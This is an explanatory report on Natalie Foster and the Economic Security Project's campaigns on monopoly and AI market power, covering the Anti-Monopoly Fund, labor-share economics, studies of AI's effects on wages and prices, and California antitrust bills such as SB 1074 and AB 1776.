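# Natalie Foster and the Economic Security Project on corporate concentration and tech power

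## How a guaranteed-income group came to work on monopoly

Natalie Foster is an American organizer and author who co-founded the Economic Security Project (ESP), a US nonprofit that campaigns for guaranteed income (regular cash payments without conditions), for tax credits that reach families as cash, and against monopoly. ESP began in 2016 with a focus on cash support. Since 2019 it has also raised money for organizations that want to regulate or break up dominant companies, and since 2023 its staff have extended that work to artificial intelligence (AI). Foster and ESP argue that if a few technology companies control AI, most of the gains from automation will go to those companies, so cash support must be combined with a policy on market power.

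Foster is no longer president of the Economic Security Project (ESP). In August 2026, ESP's *Board of Directors* page listed Foster as a board member and co-founder, Chris Hughes as board chair and Taylor Jo Isenberg as executive director. ESP still listed Foster as president and founder in December 2024, but had changed this to the current wording by July 2025. Some older biographies still give her former title.

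Foster's earlier career bears on monopoly through Peers, co-founded by Foster in 2013 to support people who work in the sharing and on-demand economy, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Natalie Foster*. These people drive, host or run errands through an online platform, and depend on a company that sets the terms. ESP was still working on the subject thirteen years later. In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, its director of policy and research, Becky Chao (2026), asked policymakers to regulate the algorithms that gig platforms use to set pay and schedules.

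Foster's book *The Guarantee* came out in April 2024. Capital & Main's *Reimagining Economic Possibilities After the Pandemic* summarizes its thesis as being that government should guarantee citizens a measure of economic security, and that pandemic measures such as the cancellation of student debt changed people's sense of what was possible. Foster extended the argument to business in an April 2026 keynote, covered in Michigan Advance's *Michigan League for Public Policy Forum examines how inequality breeds gaps* (2026). Foster said the US government already guarantees a great deal to companies and investors, including a stable currency, property rights and protection from liability, and asked why it has built nothing comparable for people. Foster also listed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, alongside Social Security as an institution that shifted power.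 This argument concerns what government is for, and leaves open which markets are too concentrated and what anyone should do about them. ESP's staff do the detailed work on those questions.

### Four terms

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* gives the example of baby food, where four companies control 89% of the market. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices, wages or terms without losing its customers, workers or suppliers to rivals. If only the manufacturer can repair a farmer's tractor and it breaks down at planting time, the farmer will pay roughly what the manufacturer asks. Concentration and power often go together, but a market can have one without the other. Two gas stations on opposite corners may compete hard on price, while a small pharmacy forty miles from the next one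 can raise its prices without losing many customers.

ESP is not always careful with numbers in its public material. *Shaping Markets* puts the cost of monopoly at $5,000 a year for the average American. Chao (2024), in *Beyond Monopolies*, gives roughly the same sum per household, which is much less per person. *Shaping Markets* also projects that each US industry will have only one company by 2070 at the current rate of consolidation. This extends a trend for decades without support and should not be taken as a forecast.

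The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers. Suppose a bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying for flour and electricity, and it pays $600 of that to its staff. The labor share is 60%. If the owner buys a machine, lets some staff go and pays those who remain a total of $450 from the same $1,000, the labor share falls to 45%, even though nobody who stayed took a cut in hourly pay.

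The AI stack is the set of layers that make up the AI industry. When someone asks a phone app to draft a letter to their landlord, the app passes the request to another company's model, which runs in a cloud provider's data center on a chipmaker's processors. Chao stresses that customers see only the top layer. They may have dozens of apps to choose from, while a handful of companies supply the chips and computing power underneath all of them.

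### The Anti-Monopoly Fund

ESP's turn to monopoly began with a May 9, 2019 op-ed in the *New York Times*, in which Hughes, a co-founder of both Facebook and ESP, argued that it was time to break Facebook up. Chao writes in *From Moment to Movement*, the 2022 report on what followed, that so many legislators, funders, small-business owners and organizers responded that ESP looked for a way to turn the attention into something lasting. The groups already working on monopoly had little money for campaigns, few staff who were not lawyers or economists, and little contact with one another across industries.

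ESP opened the Anti-Monopoly Fund in October 2019. According to Justice Catalyst, a legal nonprofit that was one of the first funders, the Fund started with a $10 million commitment from institutional funders, family foundations and individual donors, and ESP planned to close it in March 2021. The other initial funders were the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network, the Hewlett, Nathan Cummings and Knight foundations, and Way to Win. The Wallace Global Fund joined that December, and the MacArthur and Surdna foundations also contributed. The pandemic disrupted the schedule, the funders wanted to continue, and the Fund was still making grants in the summer of 2022.

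ESP wanted to fund both the organizations that had put antitrust back into political debate and newer groups that could connect monopoly with people's daily lives. The first round of grants went to 16 organizations (Economic Security Project, *Anti-Monopoly Fund announces first round of investments*, 2019). They included the Open Markets Institute, a veteran of the field; the Athena Coalition, an alliance of more than forty groups campaigning against Amazon's power; the racial-justice organization Color Of Change; and a network of artists making protest posters. Most grants were to be between $25,000 and $300,000. For the next round, ESP asked for proposals on drugs, health care, farming and finance, and on how concentration affects women and people of color. ESP made academic grants through a separate open call, with advice from a committee of scholars. It received nearly 80 proposals and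 gave $750,000 in total to 26 of them.

By the summer of 2022 the Fund had made 122 grants, worth $9.74 million, to 81 organizations and individuals. The grants averaged about $80,000, and the smallest was $5,000. About $4.2 million went to policy analysis, $3.9 million to organizing, $1.3 million to academic research, and only $400,000 to work on "narrative and culture". About $2.9 million of the total was 501(c)(4) money, from the kind of US nonprofit that can lobby far more freely than a charity. Hughes paid the additional $1.6 million it cost to run the Fund, so all of the outside funders' money went to grantees.

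### What the Fund can claim

Chao was ESP's director of antimonopoly when the 2022 report came out. The report cites no outside evaluation, and its claims vary a lot in strength.

The firmest claims are about what the Fund's money paid for directly. The Fund helped to start five organizations, including the American Economic Liberties Project and the Tech Oversight Project, and supported eight new programs at existing organizations. To ESP's knowledge, 59% of the groups the Fund supported had never before received antimonopoly money from the participating foundations. That is decent evidence that the Fund widened the field, though "helped to start" could mean it provided anything from a small part of a group's budget to most of it.

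A second group of results came from the grantees. U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, campaigned for a legal right to repair, and New York later passed a law covering electronics and Colorado one covering powered wheelchairs. Several people from organizations in the Fund's network testified to the House antitrust subcommittee during its investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. When a House committee took up the resulting bills, the Fund paid for groups to get constituents to call their representatives. ESP did some of this work itself through its director of government affairs, Alex Harman, who led a coalition that coordinated much of the movement. The Fund can fairly claim some credit for these results, but how much is unknown.

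Chao also counts among the signs of success Lina Khan's appointment to lead the FTC, Jonathan Kanter's to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, and President Biden's 2021 executive order on competition, with its 72 directives, and writes that "we've secured once-unthinkable wins." This claims much more credit than the evidence supports. Grantees did promote candidates for these jobs, but Biden made the appointments, and by Chao's own account people in ESP's network had been pressing for some of the order's contents for over a decade. The House investigation took 16 months and ended in October 2020, so it began around June 2019, about four months before the Fund existed. When Economic Security Project announced its first grants, it mentioned that two federal agencies, the House subcommittee and nearly every state attorney general had already opened investigations of Facebook. The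 Fund joined a movement that was already winning attention, and probably made it larger and broader.

Chao is more persuasive on what went wrong. The Fund made no renewable multi-year grants, which young organizations need most. Interest came mainly from progressive and center-left groups, although action on farm monopolies and some other issues has support in both parties. A 20-month campaign to waive patent rules on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments ended without the waiver campaigners wanted.

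The 2024 sequel, *Beyond Monopolies*, is slightly more modest in tone. It says ESP's work "informed" the Biden administration and "helped" to create the conditions for change. In it, Chao lays out a four-part strategy: use existing law against abuses at every level of government, pass new laws for fair and open markets, invest public money in institutions that supply basic goods, and bring more kinds of people into the movement. The third part goes well beyond antitrust. ESP has since given it its own fund, the Public Options for America Fund, which appears next to the older fund in ESP's *Shaping Markets Field Building*.

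### From Big Tech to AI

Technology was the Fund's main target from the start, and ESP ran its own campaign on it, *Rein in Big Tech*. The campaign's best-known product was Big Tech Detective, a browser extension that showed users how much of the web runs on the largest companies' infrastructure and let them temporarily block those companies. A reporter for the *Telegraph* tried to go 24 hours without five of them and found it nearly impossible. This is a vivid demonstration of dependence, but it cannot show whether people depend on these companies because rivals were shut out or because the products are good.

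ESP took up AI on October 25, 2023, when it and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator held a public conversation on antimonopoly and AI between Hughes and Ganesh Sitaraman, a legal scholar who has written on the subject. ESP also ran a workshop on designing public AI, which is publicly backed AI that serves public purposes. In February 2024, Chao wrote in *Beyond Monopolies* that control over AI, and its benefits, should go to the public and "not just to Big Tech." Chao published a paper on the political economy of AI that June.

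The April 2026 brief is the fullest version so far. Chao discusses antitrust tools for the AI stack alongside unemployment insurance, tax reform and an income floor for displaced workers, and warns that cash should not become an excuse for replacing people with machines. Chao also says the ideas need more analysis and experiment before they are ready to become policy.

Economic Security Project's *The Affordability Framework* (2025), by Chao and Mike Konczal, gives the simplest explanation of why a cash group would work on monopoly. It traces high living costs to both "broken markets" and "broken incomes." A monthly check raises what a family can spend, but it does not change what the only hospital in the county charges. ESP now does much of this work under the heading of affordability, and Rein in Big Tech is not on the list of campaigns that accompanies the framework on ESP's website.

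### Who does the work, and who pays for it

Foster makes the broad public case for economic guarantees. Hughes chairs the board, wrote the op-ed that started the antimonopoly work and paid the Fund's running costs. Chao writes most of the papers on markets and AI. Teri Olle, ESP's vice president of states strategy, directs Economic Security California Action, the advocacy arm that sponsors competition and AI bills in Sacramento. She usually speaks for ESP there. These roles were visible in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had published policy proposals that included a public wealth fund. In a news report that ESP reposted, Chao appears as the author of a policy memo, and Olle asks whether OpenAI was doing anything to get its ideas into law.

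It is awkward for a campaign against concentrated wealth to depend on it. Hughes's money in the Fund comes from Facebook, Hewlett's from a founder of Hewlett-Packard, and Omidyar's from the founder of eBay. The conservative website InfluenceWatch makes a related charge in its profile *Natalie Foster*, which describes ESP as an initiative inside the Hopewell Fund, a nonprofit that it ties to the "dark money organization" Arabella Advisors. The profile still lists Foster as president, so at least part of it is out of date. The charge of secrecy also fits the Anti-Monopoly Fund poorly, because Chao names all of its funders, though not how much each gave.

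Chao does not answer the objection in the 2022 report, but does write that the other side's resources vastly outweigh the movement's. Google's parent company spent over $13 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone, more than the $11.34 million that the Fund had moved in almost three years. Booksellers and warehouse workers cannot match that with their own money, so the movement takes money from foundations. A list of grants cannot show whether that money shapes what the movement asks for, but the movement does depend on it. The Fund's grants were short, the groups it helped to start have to keep raising money, and in 2022 Chao expected ESP to make fewer large investments as the foundations began to pay those groups directly.

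## Why market power could send the gains from automation to a few firms

Foster's briefest argument for combining cash support with market policy appears in The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025), an article about universal basic income. Foster compared an income floor to a trampoline, which people cannot fall through and can use to jump back up. But Foster also said that "a few powerful tech companies" were shaping the future of AI, had been concentrating power and wealth since the internet boom, and had avoided regulation because of their "sheer size and force." Foster concluded that the country needed both social policy and policy "to deal with these concentrated markets."

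Foster did not say in the article that the gains from automation would go to those few companies. The closest prediction came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, who expected most of the gains to go to "the owners of the technology." That is a much larger group, because it includes anyone who holds shares in a firm that replaces staff with software, and these owners could profit even in a market with fifty competitors. How much antimonopoly policy can achieve depends on which of these groups receives the gains.

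### The steps of the argument

A reader has to piece the full argument together from Chao's papers and Foster's remarks and use standard economics to fill in some of the steps.

The argument starts with the inputs an AI company needs. Chao's *Building a New Political Economy for AI* (2024), written after a workshop with 35 experts, lists data, labor and energy as the critical inputs and says that only a small number of firms can afford to train large language models. By April 2026 Chao had moved the emphasis to chips, computing power and cloud services, which come from "a handful of gatekeepers." This makes the argument stronger, because Chao describes how much data companies collect but gives no evidence that their rivals cannot get enough of it.

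Companies that build models and apps have to buy from the gatekeepers, and Chao points out that the gatekeepers often compete with them. A gatekeeper could charge these competitors more or give its own products better access. Chao also worries that infrastructure companies' investments in model developers could close off supply to everyone else.

The argument also requires these same companies to raise prices and hold down pay, and ESP's support for this step is weaker than it seems. Economic Security Project says that monopoly in general leaves consumers with more expensive choices and workers with less bargaining power. But Chao's AI examples are landlords with pricing software and gig platforms whose algorithms set pay. Those companies use AI rather than supply it, and Chao gives no example of a chip, cloud or model company that overcharges. In economic theory, a supplier without close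 rivals can charge well above cost, so if a customer saves $100 by automating a task, the supplier may be able to take $80 of it.

Chao warns that AI could enrich "a select few" and collapse the labor share, but does not explain how automation would weaken workers' bargaining position. The usual explanation is that automation gives employers a substitute for workers and leaves workers with fewer other jobs to move to. If software can do half of a paralegal's tasks, for example, a threat to leave carries less weight because the employer can use the software and other law firms want fewer paralegals. This can happen even if many AI companies compete with each other.

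Foster and Chao both say that profit leads to political influence, the last step in the argument. Foster attributes the lack of regulation to the companies' size, and Chao wrote in 2024 that the industry was using its resources to stop any regulation that would hold it accountable. The record is more mixed. The Senate's version of the 2025 budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but senators removed the provision at the last moment, according to The New Republic.

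### Markups, automation and the labor share

Market power and automation can each reduce workers' share of income, and a simple formula separates the two effects. It is an illustration from standard economics and not ESP's own. In a firm that buys no materials, the labor share is

labor share = a / m

where m is the markup and a is labor's weight in production, meaning the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labor. The formula follows from how firms hire. A firm that keeps its costs down and cannot influence wages will hire until the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, valued at the cost of producing that output. Total wages then come to a times the value of all output at cost. Customers pay m times that cost, so workers receive a/m of the revenue.

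| Case | a | m | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 1.1 | 64% |
| Higher markup | 0.7 | 1.4 | 50% |
| Automation | 0.6 | 1.1 | 55% |
| Higher markup and automation | 0.6 | 1.4 | 43% |
| Automation, price equal to cost | 0.6 | 1.0 | 60% |

When the markup rises from 1.1 to 1.4, the labor share falls from 64% to 50%, although the technology is the same. ESP's argument is about this loss. But if the markup stays at 1.1 and automation lowers labor's weight to 0.6, the share still falls to 55%, with no increase in market power. Even under perfect competition, where price equals cost, workers would get 60%, less than they had at the start. Antimonopoly policy can therefore reverse the loss from a higher markup, but only part of the loss from automation.

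If the firm's revenue grew by about 16%, workers as a group would earn as much with a 55% share as they did with 64%.

In an interview with the research organization Forethought, the economist Phil Trammell argues that full automation would make capital and labor "gross substitutes", which means that as machines become cheaper and more plentiful, their owners' share of income grows. In the formula, a would fall toward zero even without a monopoly, and the markup would hardly matter to workers.

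### What the studies that ESP cites measured

Chao cites research on rents, wages and young people's jobs to show that AI is already doing harm. Only the research on rents is directly about market power.

Chao says corporate landlords who used RealPage's software charged renters 4% more, or $70 a month on average, citing a 2024 paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim and a White House analysis from December 2024. The paper's subtitle, "Efficiency Gains or Price Coordination?", gives two possible explanations for higher rents. Software that estimates demand better than a building manager can raise rents without any abuse. But if landlords who ought to compete end up pricing together, a tenant who leaves will find the same rent across the street. Chao adds, citing a 2019 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, that algorithms can come to coordinate prices without exchanging data or being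 told to cooperate. AI can help create market power for landlords in this way, but that isn't evidence about whether a chipmaker or a cloud company overcharges.

The figure on pay comes from *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025). They used the job histories of 138 million US workers and scored each firm by how much of its staff's work a language model could do or speed up, based on the staff it had just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared the least exposed fifth of firms with all the others. Pay moved in parallel in the two groups until 2022, and afterwards it fell by 4.5% at the more exposed firms relative to the least exposed fifth. The figure is for starting pay in new positions, not employees' average wages as Chao describes it, so people who stayed in their jobs may have lost nothing. The study did not measure market power, and the drop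 at firms with fewer than 50 employees was about as large as the overall drop, which does not suggest that giant employers caused it.

In August 2026, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín released a revision, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, that does try to measure employers' power. This time they compared occupations within knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and professional services. In government data, pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen 4.9% by 2025 relative to pay in one at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. In separate job-history data, the same increase in exposure reduced the rate of direct moves between jobs by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level.

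They also estimated how strongly pay affects whether people leave. An employer has more power over wages when workers are less likely to quit over low pay. After ChatGPT's release, departures became less sensitive to pay, especially in the most exposed occupations. Under a textbook rule, the estimates imply that for the most exposed fifth of workers, the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what the worker earns grew from about 10% of the wage to about 17%. A gap like this would further reduce the labor share, from 58% to 54% in the starting case above.

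This is the best evidence for the claim about pay, but it is less solid than those numbers make it look. Azar and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and say the pattern could arise simply because employers want fewer people for this kind of work. Without the statistical weights that make occupations comparable, their average estimate from the government data shrinks to about a quarter of its size. They now find that starting pay fell more than twice as much at firms with over 250 employees as at those with under 50, which fits an explanation based on employer power better than the 2025 results did. But these employers are mostly buyers of AI, so their power over wages is distinct from the power of "a few powerful tech companies."

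On young people's jobs, Chao cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% in relative terms, after allowing for shocks to particular firms, while that of experienced workers held steady. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations. The gap between the two groups grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Only part of the 19% is lost jobs, because since November 2022 young people's employment had fallen about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grown about 10% in the less exposed ones. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people.

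Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it opened before AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They did not measure market power. They found that base pay had changed little, which is hard to reconcile with Azar and colleagues' finding that pay fell and employment did not.

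ESP's figures on monopoly in general are much weaker than any of this research, and *Shaping Markets* gives no source for them. The $5,000 annual cost of monopoly comes to $1.7 trillion if it applies to each of roughly 340 million Americans, but to about $650 billion if it applies to each of roughly 130 million households. The projection of one company per industry by 2070 does not follow from the examples beside it, such as the four companies that ESP says hold 98% of the cell phone market, because four companies can share a market for decades without becoming one.

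### Furman's objection

Jason Furman, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, disputes that AI is a concentrated market at all. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes the core of Furman's February 2026 *New York Times* essay, which argues that customers can switch so easily that AI companies have to pass on the gains from innovation. The usual $20 monthly subscription has stayed at that price for three years while the product has improved enormously. Performance at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell in price by about 70% a year, from $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in late 2022 to $0.40 by the time of the essay. Furman adds that staff also move freely between AI companies, whereas Silicon Valley firms once agreed not to poach from one another. That counts against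 the idea that AI companies hold down their own employees' pay. Furman thinks regulation may still be necessary to manage risks, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*.

Other evidence on prices supports Furman. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer's own graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving.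 This short lag is also hard to reconcile with the idea that exclusive data keeps rivals out.

But falling prices do not prove that markups are low. If the price of using a model falls 10-fold while the cost of running it falls 15-fold, the markup rises by half.

Chao cites Furman's essay and replies that competition among models and apps can be fragile, and that the real bottleneck is in the infrastructure beneath them. The evidence for this is strong for chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. Research spending explains little of the difference, since all operating expenses, including research, came to $9.2 billion. Net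 income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, which explains some of this profit. High profits also attract competitors. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even so, Nvidia's margin was higher than a year earlier. Google is also a gatekeeper like Nvidia, because it is one of the three largest cloud companies.

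Cloud computing is concentrated too, but its leaders are less secure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's third-quarter share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower. Anthropic, which develops AI models, and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Such changes are unusual in an industry heading toward monopoly.

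Few companies could match the spending of the largest technology companies. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion for 2026. However, these companies are expanding supply as fast as they can, whereas a textbook monopolist would restrict it. Model developers help pay for the expansion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

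Chao's reply to Furman therefore holds well for chips but less well for cloud computing. It also changes which few firms stand to gain. If model developers cut their own prices to compete while still paying Nvidia's prices, much of the gain goes to their customers and to Nvidia, and the developers may keep little of it.

More competition might not protect workers. Employers automate a task when software can do it for less than a person. If competition lowered chip prices, AI would cost less and more tasks would be worth automating. Consumers and start-ups would gain, but workers who do those tasks, such as paralegals, might not.

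## Competition rules for platforms and AI suppliers

Most of the rules that ESP proposes for AI suppliers are meant to stop cloud companies from abusing their position when they rent computing power to AI developers and also sell models that compete with those developers' models.

Here is a hypothetical example of how the abuse could work. The cloud company spends 60 cents on the computing needed to answer a batch of customers' questions, and it charges the developer $1 for that computing. Both companies spend another 30 cents per batch on research and sales, and both sell the batch for $1.20. The developer spends $1.30 and loses 10 cents, while the cloud company spends 90 cents and makes 30 cents, even though its model is no better and no cheaper to run.

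The cloud company might not want to do this. It makes 40 cents on computing when a customer chooses the developer, but only 30 cents when the customer chooses the cloud company's own model. Driving the developer out would cost it money at first, and would be profitable only if it could raise prices later or if the developer threatened another part of its business.

### Rules for the cloud company

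Non-discrimination rules would require the cloud company to give all customers in similar situations equal service on equal terms. Chao relies on *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article by the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. Chao explains that such rules could stop a company that works in several layers of the AI stack from charging competitors more or refusing to deal with them. The cloud company could no longer cut the developer off, or put its jobs at the back of the queue when chips are short.

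The rules would do less about price. If the cloud company has to charge its own model team the same $1, the team will show a loss of 10 cents and the computing department a profit of 40 cents. The company as a whole still makes 30 cents, and the developer still loses money. A regulator could go further and make the company price its model as if the $1 were a real cost, but then its customers would pay at least $1.30. The rule also does not limit what the cloud company charges everyone, so equal terms can still be expensive.

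Self-preferencing is when a platform favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. A ban on the practice covers more than price. For example, a cloud company might list its own AI model first in the catalog that business customers choose from, or make it the default. Enforcing a ban requires deciding what a neutral list looks like and whether a bundle that customers find convenient counts as favoritism.

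Data portability and interoperability would make it easier for the developer to switch cloud providers. Portability means customers can take their data elsewhere in a usable form, and interoperability means competing services can work together. Chao again cites Narechania and Sitaraman. If the cloud company raised its price, the developer could move its data and software to another cloud. But the developer may have few alternatives, because the three largest cloud companies all have their own models and chips are scarce.

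In 2024 Chao also listed structural separation, which would bar one company from owning both the cloud and the model, to remove conflicts of interest from the AI supply chain. In the example, a separately owned model business would really pay the $1, with no parent company to cover its loss, and the cloud company would have no reason to favor it. Separation is the most effective rule against favoritism and also the bluntest. Customers who paid $1.20 might pay more, and any savings from designing the model and the data center together would disappear. Chao's 2026 brief does not mention separation.

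Antitrust cases need no new law, and Chao's 2024 list includes merger challenges and suits over unfair methods of competition. But cases are slow, so a developer that loses 10 cents a batch may not survive until the verdict, and winning may change little. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026), courts found that Google had illegally monopolized online search and advertising technology, but by April 2026 none had made it sell any part of its business.

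### Stakes in AI developers

The cloud company could also buy part of the developer. In December 2023, The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other groups, including ESP, wrote about such minority stakes to Lael Brainard, who chaired the White House Competition Council. They named Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic, and called such efforts to control AI companies dangerous to competition. They asked the administration to explore structural separation, non-discrimination rules and public options. Two of the other signers had started with help from ESP's Anti-Monopoly Fund.

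A stake can weaken competition. If the cloud company owns a fifth of the developer, it shares in the developer's profits and has less reason to compete hard for the same customers. It may also require the developer to commit to buying its computing. But the letter's signers also stressed how expensive AI infrastructure is, which is one reason developers need rich investors. Without the cloud company's money, there might be one fewer competitor.

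The FTC has since looked into both subjects. In January 2025, its staff published a nonbinding report on AI partnerships and investments, which Chao cites when asking whether the deals create bottlenecks. By February 2026, the FTC was also investigating whether Microsoft makes it harder for customers to use Windows and Office on rival clouds. That investigation is closer to Chao's interoperability proposal than to the letter's concern about stakes.

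### Algorithms that set prices and pay

Chao asks policymakers to prohibit two uses of AI in pricing. In personalized pricing, a company uses data such as a customer's location, credit history and browsing to work out how much that customer would pay. In algorithmic collusion, competing sellers use software that keeps prices high, which Chao says happened with landlords' rent software. Chao also wants regulation of algorithms that set pay. Some nursing apps offer different pay for different shifts without explaining how they set it, and encourage nurses to compete by naming the lowest hourly rate they would accept.

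Deciding which practices a law should prohibit is difficult. A student discount is a personalized price, and a hospital that offers extra pay for an unpopular night shift is adjusting wages to demand. Chao does not say which practices a law should permit.

California passed AB 325 in 2025 to address collusion. Consumer Federation of America (2025) describes the law as a ban on pricing algorithms trained on competitors' nonpublic data. Such a ban would be hard to apply to the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied, which can learn to coordinate without exchanging data. It also does not cover a store that uses its own records to set a separate price for each customer.

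The 2025 law also made it easier to bring a case. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. Business groups had warned of a flood of frivolous suits. By September 2026, only one suit appeared to have been filed, in which consumers accused a network of gas stations of coordinating prices through software, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026).

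### The BASED Act

In 2026, ESP's California arm, Economic Security California Action, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator sponsored a state bill to ban self-preferencing by dominant platforms. *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026) announced the bill, SB 1074, the Blocking Anticompetitive Self-preferencing by Entrenched Dominant platforms (BASED) Act, on March 18. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it.

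The bill covered a platform only if it had averaged at least 100 million monthly active US users over the previous 24 months and its owner had averaged at least $1 trillion in stock market value. From 2030, a private valuation of that size would also have counted. The Judiciary Committee's staff expected the bill to cover only Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

These companies could not have treated their own products more favorably than comparable products from businesses that use the platform. The bill's examples of prohibited conduct included:

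- manipulating search results, or favoring whichever seller earns the platform the most;
- using sellers' private data to develop or market competing products;
- putting a business at an unreasonable cost disadvantage, or restricting its freedom to set its own prices;
- making access or good placement depend on buying another of the owner's products, when a less restrictive way to integrate them exists.

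A second ban covered restrictions on independence and interoperability. A platform could not deny other businesses the features, operating systems or hardware that its own products use, or deny users a portable copy of their data. It could not use AI summaries or shopping assistants that systematically favored its own products, unless it could show that it applied the same neutral method to everyone.

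The bill's safe harbor let a company defend itself by proving that its conduct was narrowly tailored, nonpretextual and reasonably necessary for a purpose that helps competition, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm in the same market. Plaintiffs did not first have to show harm to competition, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026). Injured businesses and consumers, the state attorney general and district attorneys could all sue for triple damages.

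The bill would probably not have covered the cloud company in the example. It defined a platform as a digital interface through which businesses connect with consumers or other businesses. A catalog of AI models might fit that definition, but renting out processors fits it poorly, and a service for software developers is very unlikely to have 100 million US users a month. If the cloud company's owner also ran a huge app store, the bill would have governed how the store treated the developer's app. It would have had little effect on what the developer paid for computing, because self-preferencing had to take place "on or through" the covered platform. A chipmaker like Nvidia, however valuable, would not have been covered for the same reasons.

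So the bill did not cover the layer of the AI stack that worries Chao most. It would still have mattered to AI start-ups that depend on app stores and search results to find customers, and hundreds of start-ups supported it.

The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 8-1 on April 14. On April 20 the Privacy Committee split 3-3, which stopped it.

Opponents argued that the bill would damage products people like. Google told the Privacy Committee that free business profiles depend on links between Maps and Search, and that it might have to separate email, word processing and calendars that small businesses use together. It cited an app industry group's survey, which estimated that delayed features under similar European rules cost small developers $109,000 to $375,000 a year. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said companies near the thresholds would have less reason to hire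 and grow. This argument is weak because very few companies are near $1 trillion.

The Chamber's coalition had a better argument about the safe harbor. A restriction that protects phone users' privacy may hurt app makers, and if a court treated the two groups as separate markets, the benefit to users would not count in the company's defense.

Opponents also pointed to the California Law Revision Commission, which studies possible changes to state law for the legislature. *Latest California Antitrust Proposal Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, one of whose partners testified at the April 20 hearing, stresses that the Commission chose not to endorse a sweeping ban on self-preferencing. But according to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, the Commission made that choice because dominant companies in every industry can harm competition, so a new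 law should not single out one sector. The Commission also rejected a European-style approach, partly because thresholds for market power can be arbitrary. Those are fair objections to a $1 trillion cutoff, but they do not mean that self-preferencing is harmless.

Olle's main reply was about fairness. At the launch she said that "owning the stadium doesn't mean that you get to rig the game." After the vote, she turned to prices in Economic Security California Action's *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing* (2026). She cited Amazon's limits on merchants who want to charge less elsewhere, Google search results that lead travelers to more expensive flights, and the 30% that Apple takes from competitors' app sales ($3 on a $10 app) but not from its own.

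These replies show why self-preferencing can cost consumers money, but they do not address the objection about integrated products or explain how a court would tell a useful link between Maps and Search from an abusive one. Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* reports that Olle promised to return to Sacramento and that Wiener planned to revive the proposal.

### The COMPETE Act

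Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1776, an antimonopoly bill known as the COMPETE Act, on September 30, 2026. Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry wrote the bill, and Economic Security California Action was one of several sponsors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act of 1907, generally applies only when two or more companies act together. The new law, *AB 1776* (GovBuddy, 2026), makes it illegal for a single company to monopolize a market, try to, or maintain a monopoly. The same prohibitions apply to monopsony, which is dominance by a buyer, such as the only large employer of nurses in a region. Companies may still gain market power through better products or business skill. Small businesses with up to 100 employees and $10 million in average annual sales are exempt if they are independently owned and both the business and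 its officers are based in California.

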